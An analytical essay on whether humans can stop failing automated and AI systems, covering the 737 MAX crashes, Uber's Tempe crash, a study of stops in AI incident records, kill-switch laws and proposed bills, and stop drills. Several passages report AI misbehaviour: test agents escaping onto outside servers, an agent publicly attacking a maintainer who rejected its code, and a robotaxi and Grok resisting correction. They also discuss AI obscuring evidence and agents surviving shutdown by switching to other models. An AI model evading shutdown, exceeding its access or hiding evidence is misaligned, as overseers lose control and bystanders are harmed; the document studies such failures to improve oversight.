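The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft on consecutive days. Before the first, the captain discussed the new sensor with an engineer, which KNKT says helped him identify the problem. According to the House report, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what was happening. The captain turned the motor off, turned it on again to see whether the problem returned, and then turned it off for the rest of the flight. He had the context that Bainbridge thought an operator would lack in an emergency, and the help of a pilot who had no controls to handle. But he did not record in the maintenance log that he had used the cut-out switches, so the next crew did not know.

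The crew of flight 610 briefly extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive. They then fought it for about six more minutes, during which it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. By the end, holding the nose up took more than 100 pounds of force on the control column, above the regulatory limit of 75.

### Why the manual back-up failed

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to counter a false MCAS activation with the electric trim switches, then, if necessary, to disconnect the trim motor and turn the trim wheel by hand, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The order matters because the cut-out switches disconnect the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS, so pilots who use them while the aircraft is badly out of trim have only the wheel to correct it.

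On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, MCAS first moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. According to the NTSB, the captain began to trim against it electrically about three seconds after the movement stopped, some 12 seconds after it had started, and he only partly corrected it. MCAS activated again and the captain countered it, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew turned off the stabiliser motor. In the cockpit recording, as described in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, both pilots strain at the wheel and say that it is not working.

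Turning the wheel moves the stabiliser against the force of the air, which rises steeply with speed. The engines were still at high thrust, and FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft accelerated towards 340 knots (630 kilometres an hour). Pulling back on the column to keep the nose up loaded the tail further. Ethiopian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, called the forces "physically unmanageable by both flight crew members". The flight data suggest that the crew turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact. The instructions told pilots to leave it off, but the manual alternative had failed. The crew briefly tried to trim electrically twice, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

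Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) emphasizes MCAS. The NTSB replied that more electric trim at the start would have kept the forces manageable, and that the crew should have disengaged the automatic throttle and reduced thrust. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* reports similar criticism from French investigators.

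The criticism of the pilots' flying is probably right, but it does not excuse the design. The pilots had to take several actions in the right order while the column shook and the warnings contradicted each other, and a delay in the early steps made the last one physically impossible. KNKT points out that the standard safety analysis left human error out of its probabilities, even though it depended on the crew to contain the fault.

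Practice might have helped, but Boeing had promoted the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. The House report describes how Boeing's chief technical pilot talked foreign airlines out of requiring any. In January 2020, after pilots in simulator tests did not use the right emergency procedures, the company recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. It also redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly.

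### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only occupant was Rafaela Vasquez, a test driver whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The main investigation is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

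The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive reports that it switched between labelling her a vehicle, "other" and further categories, and that Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that each change reset the tracking, so the system did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

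Two braking systems might have helped even then, but Uber had disabled both while the computer was driving. One was Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber said was incompatible with the self-driving system, according to Streetsblog USA. The other was the self-driving system's own emergency manoeuvre. *Blind Spot* explains that Uber had disabled it because it behaved erratically. The software instead began to slow the car gradually, and alerted Vasquez about a second after it had recognised the emergency.

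That left her roughly 0.2 seconds. At 40 miles an hour, the car covered less than 4 metres in that time, and drivers in the takeover experiments needed more than ten times as long on average. The alert therefore came too late to help her, and only a driver already watching the road could have prevented the crash.

Before the collision, Vasquez had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to an NTSB finding from in-car camera footage quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. Police found that the phone was streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages on another device. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

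It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and inadequate measures against complacency. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had no separate safety division or formal safety plan for the testing, according to Fortune (2019). Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

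Prosecutors divided the responsibility differently. In March 2019, a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that after an accident with an automated system, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the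 loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

Elish's argument is much weaker for Vasquez than for the Lion Air pilots, because Vasquez did have control of the car in Tempe. She had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and her whole job was to watch the road, but she was looking elsewhere. She had been driving for only about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB, so even the half-hour limit on attention is a weak excuse. The Lion Air pilots were trying hard to control their aircraft while a system they had never heard of worked against them.

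The objection shows that Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but not that she deserved all of it. Suppose a company's test drivers watch the road 95 per cent of the time, and its software fails to handle a pedestrian 20 times a year. On average, one of those failures a year will happen while the driver is looking away. The company can't know which driver it will be, but it can predict that this will happen. If a second person watches just as carefully, and independently of the first, both will be looking away in only one failure out of 400, or about once in 20 years. Two people in a car distract each other, so the real benefit would be smaller, but Uber gave up most of this protection when it removed the second person.

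Tempe is a partial example of what Elish describes. Vasquez had enough control to be at fault, but Uber had created conditions that made somebody's inattention likely and its consequences fatal. Bainbridge called the supervisor's job one of the worst types, "very boring but very responsible". Prosecuting only Vasquez may deter other drivers from watching television, but it doesn't change how companies design the job.

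Misplaced blame can also delay a repair. According to the House report, when FAA officials briefed two members of Congress in February 2019 about the Lion Air crash, they emphasized the pilots' mistakes and described the accident as a "one-off". The previous December, the FAA had estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over about 30 years, even assuming that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. If ten in 100 failed instead of one, the same method would give about 150 crashes. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and Flight 302 crashed less than a month after the briefing.

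### People who respond to AI incidents

For people who respond to AI incidents, the main burdens have been lost time and disruption. Forlini reports that Hugging Face's security team had to reconstruct an attack of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A person who spent one minute on each would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. The team used AI models for much of the analysis, so its staff probably needed less time. Hugging Face wrote that such agents increase the volume of evidence that defenders must interpret, since a failed attempt takes the agent almost no effort but someone still has to check that it failed.

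Forlini gives no figure for the staff's hours or overtime, and the strain on them is even harder to document. OpenAI's weekend alerts and round-the-clock paging could well cause lost sleep and tiredness, but the published accounts do not measure either. The nearest evidence comes from industrial plants. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979) that associated high stress and poor health with fast-changing processes and with frequent actions that operators could not take directly from their controls. Operators who could understand and control the process well reported less stress. If the same holds for AI incidents, a stop control that worked promptly would protect the responders as well as the public.

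The incident also made work for people who had no part in it. The software company JFrog had to repair the flaw in its package service that OpenAI's agents had used to get out. The agents had also entered accounts on four outside services, and OpenAI said it would notify the owners. Modal Labs appeared in news reports about the attack because one of its customers had left an unprotected entry point that the agents used as a base. Hugging Face later amended its account of the attack to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised.

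The OpenClaw user who ran to her computer was stopping her own agent, but people often cannot stop someone else's agent when it causes them trouble. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. He did not know who was running it, so he could only answer in public. It is unclear how far the agent's owner had encouraged the post.

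Volunteers also spend time on AI output that is wrong. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that about a fifth of that year's security reports were low-quality AI text and that only about one in 20 of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Three or four people spent half an hour or more on each report. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 hours for every real vulnerability, though some of that time went to mistaken reports written without AI. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports to reduce the number it received. Humans submitted most of the AI material, so the lost time is more a result of careless use than of agents out of control. Still, small checks add up quickly for volunteers, who have no employer to pay for their time.

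### What users lose when a system goes

Stopping a system can also hurt the people who depend on it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu without advance notice. OpenAI had rolled back a flattering version of GPT-4o that April, but it removed the model in August to simplify the product, not to correct a fault. Users would suffer the same losses if a model were withdrawn for safety reasons.

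Many users protested immediately. Some had built working routines around GPT-4o and found that their instructions no longer produced the same results. Others had treated the model as a companion and described losing it as a bereavement. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. Free users did not regain access. Altman later said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work, and promised plenty of notice before any final withdrawal.

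On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this could be up to 800,000 people. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep the model, and found that users depended on it for practical tasks and were emotionally attached to it. She also found that having the choice taken away was a major reason people protested.

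These posts come from people who cared enough to campaign, so they do not show how the typical user felt. They also do not establish lasting harm, since distress in the first week may pass. The loss still matters even though the companion was software, because a person who talked to the model every evening has lost a habit and a source of comfort, and may have few other comforts.

The strongest argument for giving this loss little weight is that the attachment may itself be part of the fault. A model that agrees with people too readily is pleasant to confide in, and may encourage a delusion or deepen someone's isolation. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven California lawsuits accused OpenAI of contributing to suicides and mental health crises through GPT-4o. The month before, the company had estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional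 attachment to it, which would be around 1.2 million people. Losing the model may have been a relief to some of them in the long run, though abruptly cutting off a vulnerable person could also be dangerous.

The users who would suffer most from a model's withdrawal may include those who most need it withdrawn. Their protests make it harder to withdraw the model, and a company that wants to keep them as customers will be tempted to leave a faulty but well-loved model running. Advance notice, a way to export conversations, and a similar replacement would all soften the loss. In an emergency, a developer may have only hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so it has to prepare the replacement and a plan for supporting vulnerable users while the model is still working normally.

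## Whether override mechanisms are adequately designed

Most of the cases described so far are well known because an intervention came late or went wrong, so they cannot show how often override mechanisms work. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez tried to measure this by reviewing an entire catalogue of incidents, in much less detail than the cases above. He also looked for rules that require anyone to be able to stop a system and found few.

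### What ended the recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. Perez took the 1,480 incidents it held in May 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. In 187 incidents the AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. Perez looked at a sample of the models' disagreements and wrote rules to settle them, but he decided the disputed cases involving autonomous systems or physical harm himself.

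In 972 incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Withdrawing the system afterwards did not count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The study recorded no stop, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

Something did interrupt the system in the other 241 incidents, and it was seldom a switch.

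| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Built-in cut-offs ended fewer than 3 per cent of all incidents. This is only weak evidence that they work badly, because a cut-off that works within a second usually leaves no harm to report.

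Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. He found no case in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. In 340 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but nobody had provided a way to do it. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in 126. For example, American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for years after critics had documented its errors. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for deciding whether to do so.

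The balance is reversed for physical harm, where technology was missing in 51 cases and authority in 13. For agentic systems, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in five. But 15 of those 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents, which is too few to say much about agents that delete databases.

Perez's figures show another pattern, which he does not discuss. Of the 120 incidents with agentic systems in his database, 31.7 per cent were stopped, so about 82 were not. A stop was possible but absent in 35 of the 82, so in the other 47 a stop was available and nobody used it. Better switches would not have helped in those cases because, as at Davis station, people needed to use the one they had.

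### How far to trust the figures

In 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60 per cent they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible. Chance could explain much of the 80 per cent, since two coders who each answered "no stop" at random four times out of five would agree about 65 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Perez points out that kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. He also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and reclassified five.

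The database records things that went wrong, so it probably omits cases where an engineer quietly halted an agent before it did any damage. Nobody interrupted 80 per cent of the reported incidents, but the uninterrupted share of all malfunctions may be much lower.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is the least secure result. Perez classified deepfakes and other harmful content that spreads through platforms as cases of missing authority, although he recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. A reader who gives that difficulty more weight would count many of these cases as missing technology. There is also no figure for how often the two models agreed on this point. The opposite result for physical harm does not depend on the rule about platform content, but Perez had not planned in advance to break the results down this way.

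### The seven binding rules

Perez examined forty laws, technical standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven require anyone to stop a system or make stopping possible, or give an authority the power to order a stop.

| Instrument | What it provides for | Does it reach a running system? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A built-in stop in high-risk systems; deployers must suspend risky use | Yes, but no public authority can use the built-in stop |
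| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | Yes, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the state may require it | Yes |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | After an investigation, a minister may order a company to end a violation | No |
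| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers must stop generating illegal content; regulators may suspend the service | Only the service |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers must restrict or stop a service if they discover a major security threat | Only the service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke the licence of anyone who removes the system's ability to label its output | No, only one licensee's use |

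Stopping a service often protects its users, because they can no longer reach the system, but an agent may keep working elsewhere under instructions it already has.

Vietnam's law divides responsibility most clearly, because it recognises both the company's and the state's power to act after a serious incident. Korea's emergency shutdown looks stronger as written, but any central agency may request it from a provider, a user or another agency. In an emergency, several agencies might therefore each expect another to act. None of the forty instruments specifies the order for shutting down the parts of an agentic system, or who may approve its return to service.

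### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a halt in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to monitor them against the provider's instructions and suspend a system's use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow those instructions.

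The two duties leave a gap between the company that builds the stop button and the organization that must decide when to press it. A hospital may notice that a system is giving odd results, but it usually cannot inspect the model, and it relies on the provider's instructions to monitor the system. The hospital can suspend only its own use. It must tell the provider and the authorities, but as Perez notes, the Act does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

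Neither duty applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported that month. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028. Until then, providers may include a stop button but do not have to.

Many of these systems are built on general-purpose models, and Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission real power over whether a model stays on the market, but the Act contains no emergency procedure for the firms whose servers run the model's agents.

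### Two bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law on stopping an AI system. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to maintain several ways of restraining their own models, from blocking an account or disabling one capability to a complete shutdown. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use one of these but could not shut down a model itself.

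The bill would cover a system only if training it took computing worth more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million a year from it. The department could intervene after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or, through unintended conduct, causing ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Any order it issued would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had carried out the order, which officials could check by audit or inspection.

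The proposed penalties are large but may not be large enough. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The owner of a model that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year could in theory ignore the order and still take in more than it paid, though few companies would want their customers to see them defy it.

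A bigger weakness is that, under the bill's reporting deadline, the department could easily learn of an attack after it had ended. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, while the break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days. The department might hear of an attack sooner from the victim or the press.

The bill would probably not have covered that attack anyway. Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involves a system the company offers to others. The July agents were taking a test and using a model OpenAI had not released. Companies should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a test, so the exemption makes sense for faults that stay inside one, but not once the agents have reached somebody else's servers.

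Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require companies selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but would let the companies rather than the government decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports.

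By late November 2026 the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, since both bills lapse unless passed by early January 2027. Democrats then take control of both houses, with Lieu as chair of the House Democratic caucus. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for mandatory kill switches in both parties, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

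### California's executive order

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to have a shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill defined a full shutdown as covering the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. It would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

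On 18 September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including on a kill switch for the most advanced models. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* says the order did not require anyone to install a switch. Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that it envisaged ongoing checks by an independent organisation that the switch works.

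A report recommends that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Its proposals would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and let state officials order a shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system.

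UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report, describes the safeguards on the proposed shutdown power. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order when the danger passes, and investigate afterwards. These conditions address several complaints about the Fable 5 withdrawal, when the government gave no detailed reasons and Anthropic had no set way to contest the order.

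None of this was law at the start of December 2026. According to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest that states may move faster than Congress.

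### What developers promise and what products offer

The leading laboratories' published policies on dangerous capabilities mostly concern what a company will do before it releases a model. Perez found no policy that commits a company to being able to halt a model already running.

| Framework | What it promises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | To delay development and deployment as needed, in two of three scenarios about competitors | Halting a model already in use |
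| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | To withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Anything after deployment |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | To halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards | Interrupting a model; it relies on containment |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard (2022) | To describe how to roll a system back or turn features off, and how long this takes to reach every endpoint | Any duty to build the means of doing so |

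Even a promise to halt development can end up stopping only part of it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused the internal work on the model that did not meet its stricter security controls and continued the rest of the development.

Companies can do more than they promise in their frameworks. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and its August rules let responders end a running experiment. But a company can quietly drop a practice it never promised, and an auditor has no standard to hold the company to.

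Products for ordinary customers vary more. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined thirty agents using public documents and correspondence with their developers. It found no documented stop option for several products that act on their own, including Alibaba's MobileAgent and HubSpot's Breeze. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. These products may have undocumented controls or may have changed since, but a customer who has to search for the control during an incident is in much the same position as the OpenClaw user who did not know which words would stop her agent.

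Security companies sell standalone products marketed as kill switches for agents. Buyers should verify that claim, because a product that revokes an agent's credentials may work perfectly and still leave sessions open, jobs scheduled or an unlisted copy running. Before relying on such a product, a buyer needs to know which parts of its own systems the vendor tested, how long the slowest of them took to stop, and whether anyone independent observed the test. A demonstration with one agent on the vendor's computer doesn't provide this information.

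### Is it enough that the developer can switch off its servers?

A developer might reasonably say that none of these rules and products matter much in its case. It runs the model on its own servers and can switch them off, so it has an adequate override. The argument is attractive because the power is real. It depends, however, on five premises, which correspond to the conditions for a successful intervention:

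1. The developer will notice the fault.
2. It will then decide to switch off the servers.
3. It will do so before most of the harm has happened.
4. Everything the system does depends on those servers.
5. Switching them off leaves nothing in a dangerous condition.

A developer can notice faults that show up in its model's output, and has more data for this than anyone else. But output that looks normal may still cause harm. A command to delete a volume reads the same whether the volume holds test data or a company's bookings. Banks, hospitals and other deployers often see the damage first, and the developer's override helps them only if somebody at the developer believes them and acts quickly.

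The decision also rests with a company that loses money by stopping. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the company decides whether the evidence against its own product is strong enough. Anthropic concedes in its policy that sufficiently capable AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to obscure evidence. Its remedy is a very high standard of evidence. Perez replies, convincingly, that a high standard is little help if the system under suspicion can tamper with the evidence.

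Switching off a server takes seconds or minutes, which is fast enough for a fault that develops over hours but not for a deletion that takes nine seconds. Shutting down a commercial model also stops every other customer's work. The more people a shutdown would disrupt, the longer staff will want to spend confirming that it is necessary, so a developer whose only control is a complete shutdown will tend to use it late. Being able to suspend a single account or capability would make it much easier to decide quickly.

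The premise about dependence is the weakest. Perez lists six places where people can halt an agentic system.

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Instructions the agent has already issued |
| The agent's connections to its tools | Deployer | The program, which may find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | A copy started elsewhere |
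| The servers running the model | Model developer | The program, with commands still in progress |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Whatever runs on other chips |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything the agent has done elsewhere |

The developer controls two of the six. If it switches off the model, the agent's program keeps running on someone else's server, and some programs will then switch to another company's model so that users do not notice an interruption. This reliability feature can keep the agent running despite the shutdown. No instrument in the survey covers a deployment's servers, the chips or the power supply, or provides for a halt in several places at once.

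A developer often does not know what its customers use its model for, so switching the model off would leave everything safe only by luck. The developer cannot tell whether an agent is doing something trivial or is halfway through running a payroll.

All five premises can hold for a chatbot that runs only on the developer's servers and has no tools. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts, and no part of it kept running. A faster decision to shut it down would still have prevented many of the posts. The conclusion does not follow for an agent with access to other companies' systems.

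A rough calculation shows why a better switch alone is not enough. Suppose each of the five conditions holds in 90 per cent of incidents, independently of the others. All five then hold in 59 per cent of incidents (0.9^5). If engineers perfect the switch so that it always reaches the whole system, the figure rises only to 66 per cent. Raising all five conditions to 95 per cent would bring it to 77 per cent. Modest improvements to all five conditions therefore help more than perfecting the switch, and this conclusion is robust even though the exact figures depend on the assumption of independence.

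### Should governments require a switch?

Supporters of a legal requirement argue that every developer of a very powerful system should have some minimum capacity to stop it, which someone outside the company can verify. They can argue this without claiming that a switch is sufficient. Perez's finding on agentic systems gives the argument some support, because systems without a stop usually lacked the technology for one. A company will not always build that technology on its own, since most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A company that earns $500 million a year from one model can afford to build it.

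Stopping an AI agent that uses several firms' services could require a voluntary coalition to form within minutes. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers formed such a coalition to contain the Conficker worm, which spread across the internet from late 2008. A participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Rand Paul objects that nobody has worked out what the requirement would cover. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exclude most companies that make such software, because few of them would have spent $100 million on training a model. But if the software runs on a covered model, shutting down that model stops the prescriptions too, and the doctor's supplier, which has no duty under the bill, may have no warning. His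 example is therefore a better argument for requiring backups than for having no switch. The bill would let the department require companies to prepare a move to a backup or an earlier version. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI.

A mandate would cover the largest commercial models, which mostly run on servers that their developers control or rent. It would not reach other people's copies of models whose weights are public, which gives some support to critics who consider the whole idea impractical.

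The danger that an override will become a target is harder to dismiss. Criminals, extortionists or a hostile government might want control of a mechanism that can stop a system used by millions of people, and if more organisations have the authority to use it, an impostor has more people to impersonate. The agent that deleted its files for a stranger using the owner's display name had no way to check who was giving the order. Employees can be deceived in the same way. By one account, Anthropic first heard the demand to withdraw Fable 5 in a telephone call, and an impostor could fake a call like that.

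The security of an override depends heavily on its design. Under the House bill, the government would send an order to the company, whose staff could authenticate it before acting. This is slower than a remote button, but a thief who stole the government's credentials could not switch anything off directly. Perez adds that checks on who gave an order should run independently of the agent, so that the agent cannot decide whether a command applies to it or disable the mechanism.

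Some researchers propose the opposite arrangement, in which chips stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Nobody would then have to act in an emergency, and a company that hid an incident could use its chips only until their authorisation expired. But a failure at the office that issues renewals could stop hospitals and banks along with the dangerous system, much as Google's mistaken suspension took Railway's customers offline. To reduce that risk, the scheme would need long renewal periods, which would make it useless for stopping anything quickly.

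On balance, the case for requiring companies to be able to stop their systems is stronger than the case against it, provided the rule specifies results rather than a device. It should specify how much of the system a company must be able to halt and how fast, and leave the engineering to the company. The power to order a stop needs tighter limits. Perez suggests that each order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary, and set the conditions for resuming. He would also let the authority issue orders to cloud companies and other infrastructure firms, which neither congressional bill nor SB 1047 fully does. This would extend a stop to places the developer cannot reach, but a careless order could then cut off more innocent customers.

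### What a realistic drill would measure

Requirements of this kind depend on verification, and reading a company's shutdown plan verifies only that the plan exists. Planting a harmless fault in a realistic deployment would show whether staff can stop the system, much as a fire drill shows whether people can get out of a building.

Organisers should time a drill from when the fault begins, not from when someone gives the order, so that they can measure detection, diagnosis and action separately. If they announce the drill and staff are waiting at their keyboards, they measure only the time taken to act. Some drills should therefore be unannounced, and some should take place at a weekend, since the July alerts at OpenAI fell on weekends. A senior manager should know about the drill so that nobody harms real customers by mistake.

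A drill can measure how many of a company's automated processes a stop order reaches. Suppose the organisers first place 200 harmless test jobs among the company's agents, helper programs and scheduled tasks, and each job writes the time to a protected log every second. When staff order the stop, 188 jobs stop writing within ten seconds, eight continue for an hour until their credentials expire, and four are still writing the next morning. An average would hide those last four, which are the ones that matter. The organisers, not the people being tested, have to decide where to place the jobs, because otherwise the drill would cover only the systems already in the company's inventory.

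The drill should also record what stopping the system disrupts. Useful measures include the number of unfinished transactions, the time before a backup service takes over, and whether investigators can reconstruct events from the logs. Staff should then have to restart the system, but only after showing that they have found the planted fault. Otherwise they may practise the mistake OpenAI made on 7 July, when it resumed its evaluations too soon.

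Two variations on the drill would test the weaknesses critics worry about. In one, the organisers send a forged shutdown order and see whether staff check it. In the other, the agent's program tries to avoid the stop, such as by restarting itself or switching to another model. Perez found only two cases of resistance in the incident record: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the Grok chatbot, which resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it in 2025. But a drill in which the agent always cooperates would still not test the most dangerous kind of fault.

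One successful drill of an emergency stop is weak evidence that the stop is reliable. If it would fail one time in ten, a company still has a 90 per cent chance of passing its first test. After 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent standard of confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 successes in a row, which is almost five years of monthly drills on a system that will have changed many times. Companies therefore need to test the separate parts automatically, perhaps every day, and keep the full exercise for a few occasions a year and for every major change. Most of the useful information will come from drills that fail, so a regulator should avoid punishing a company for finding and reporting a fault.
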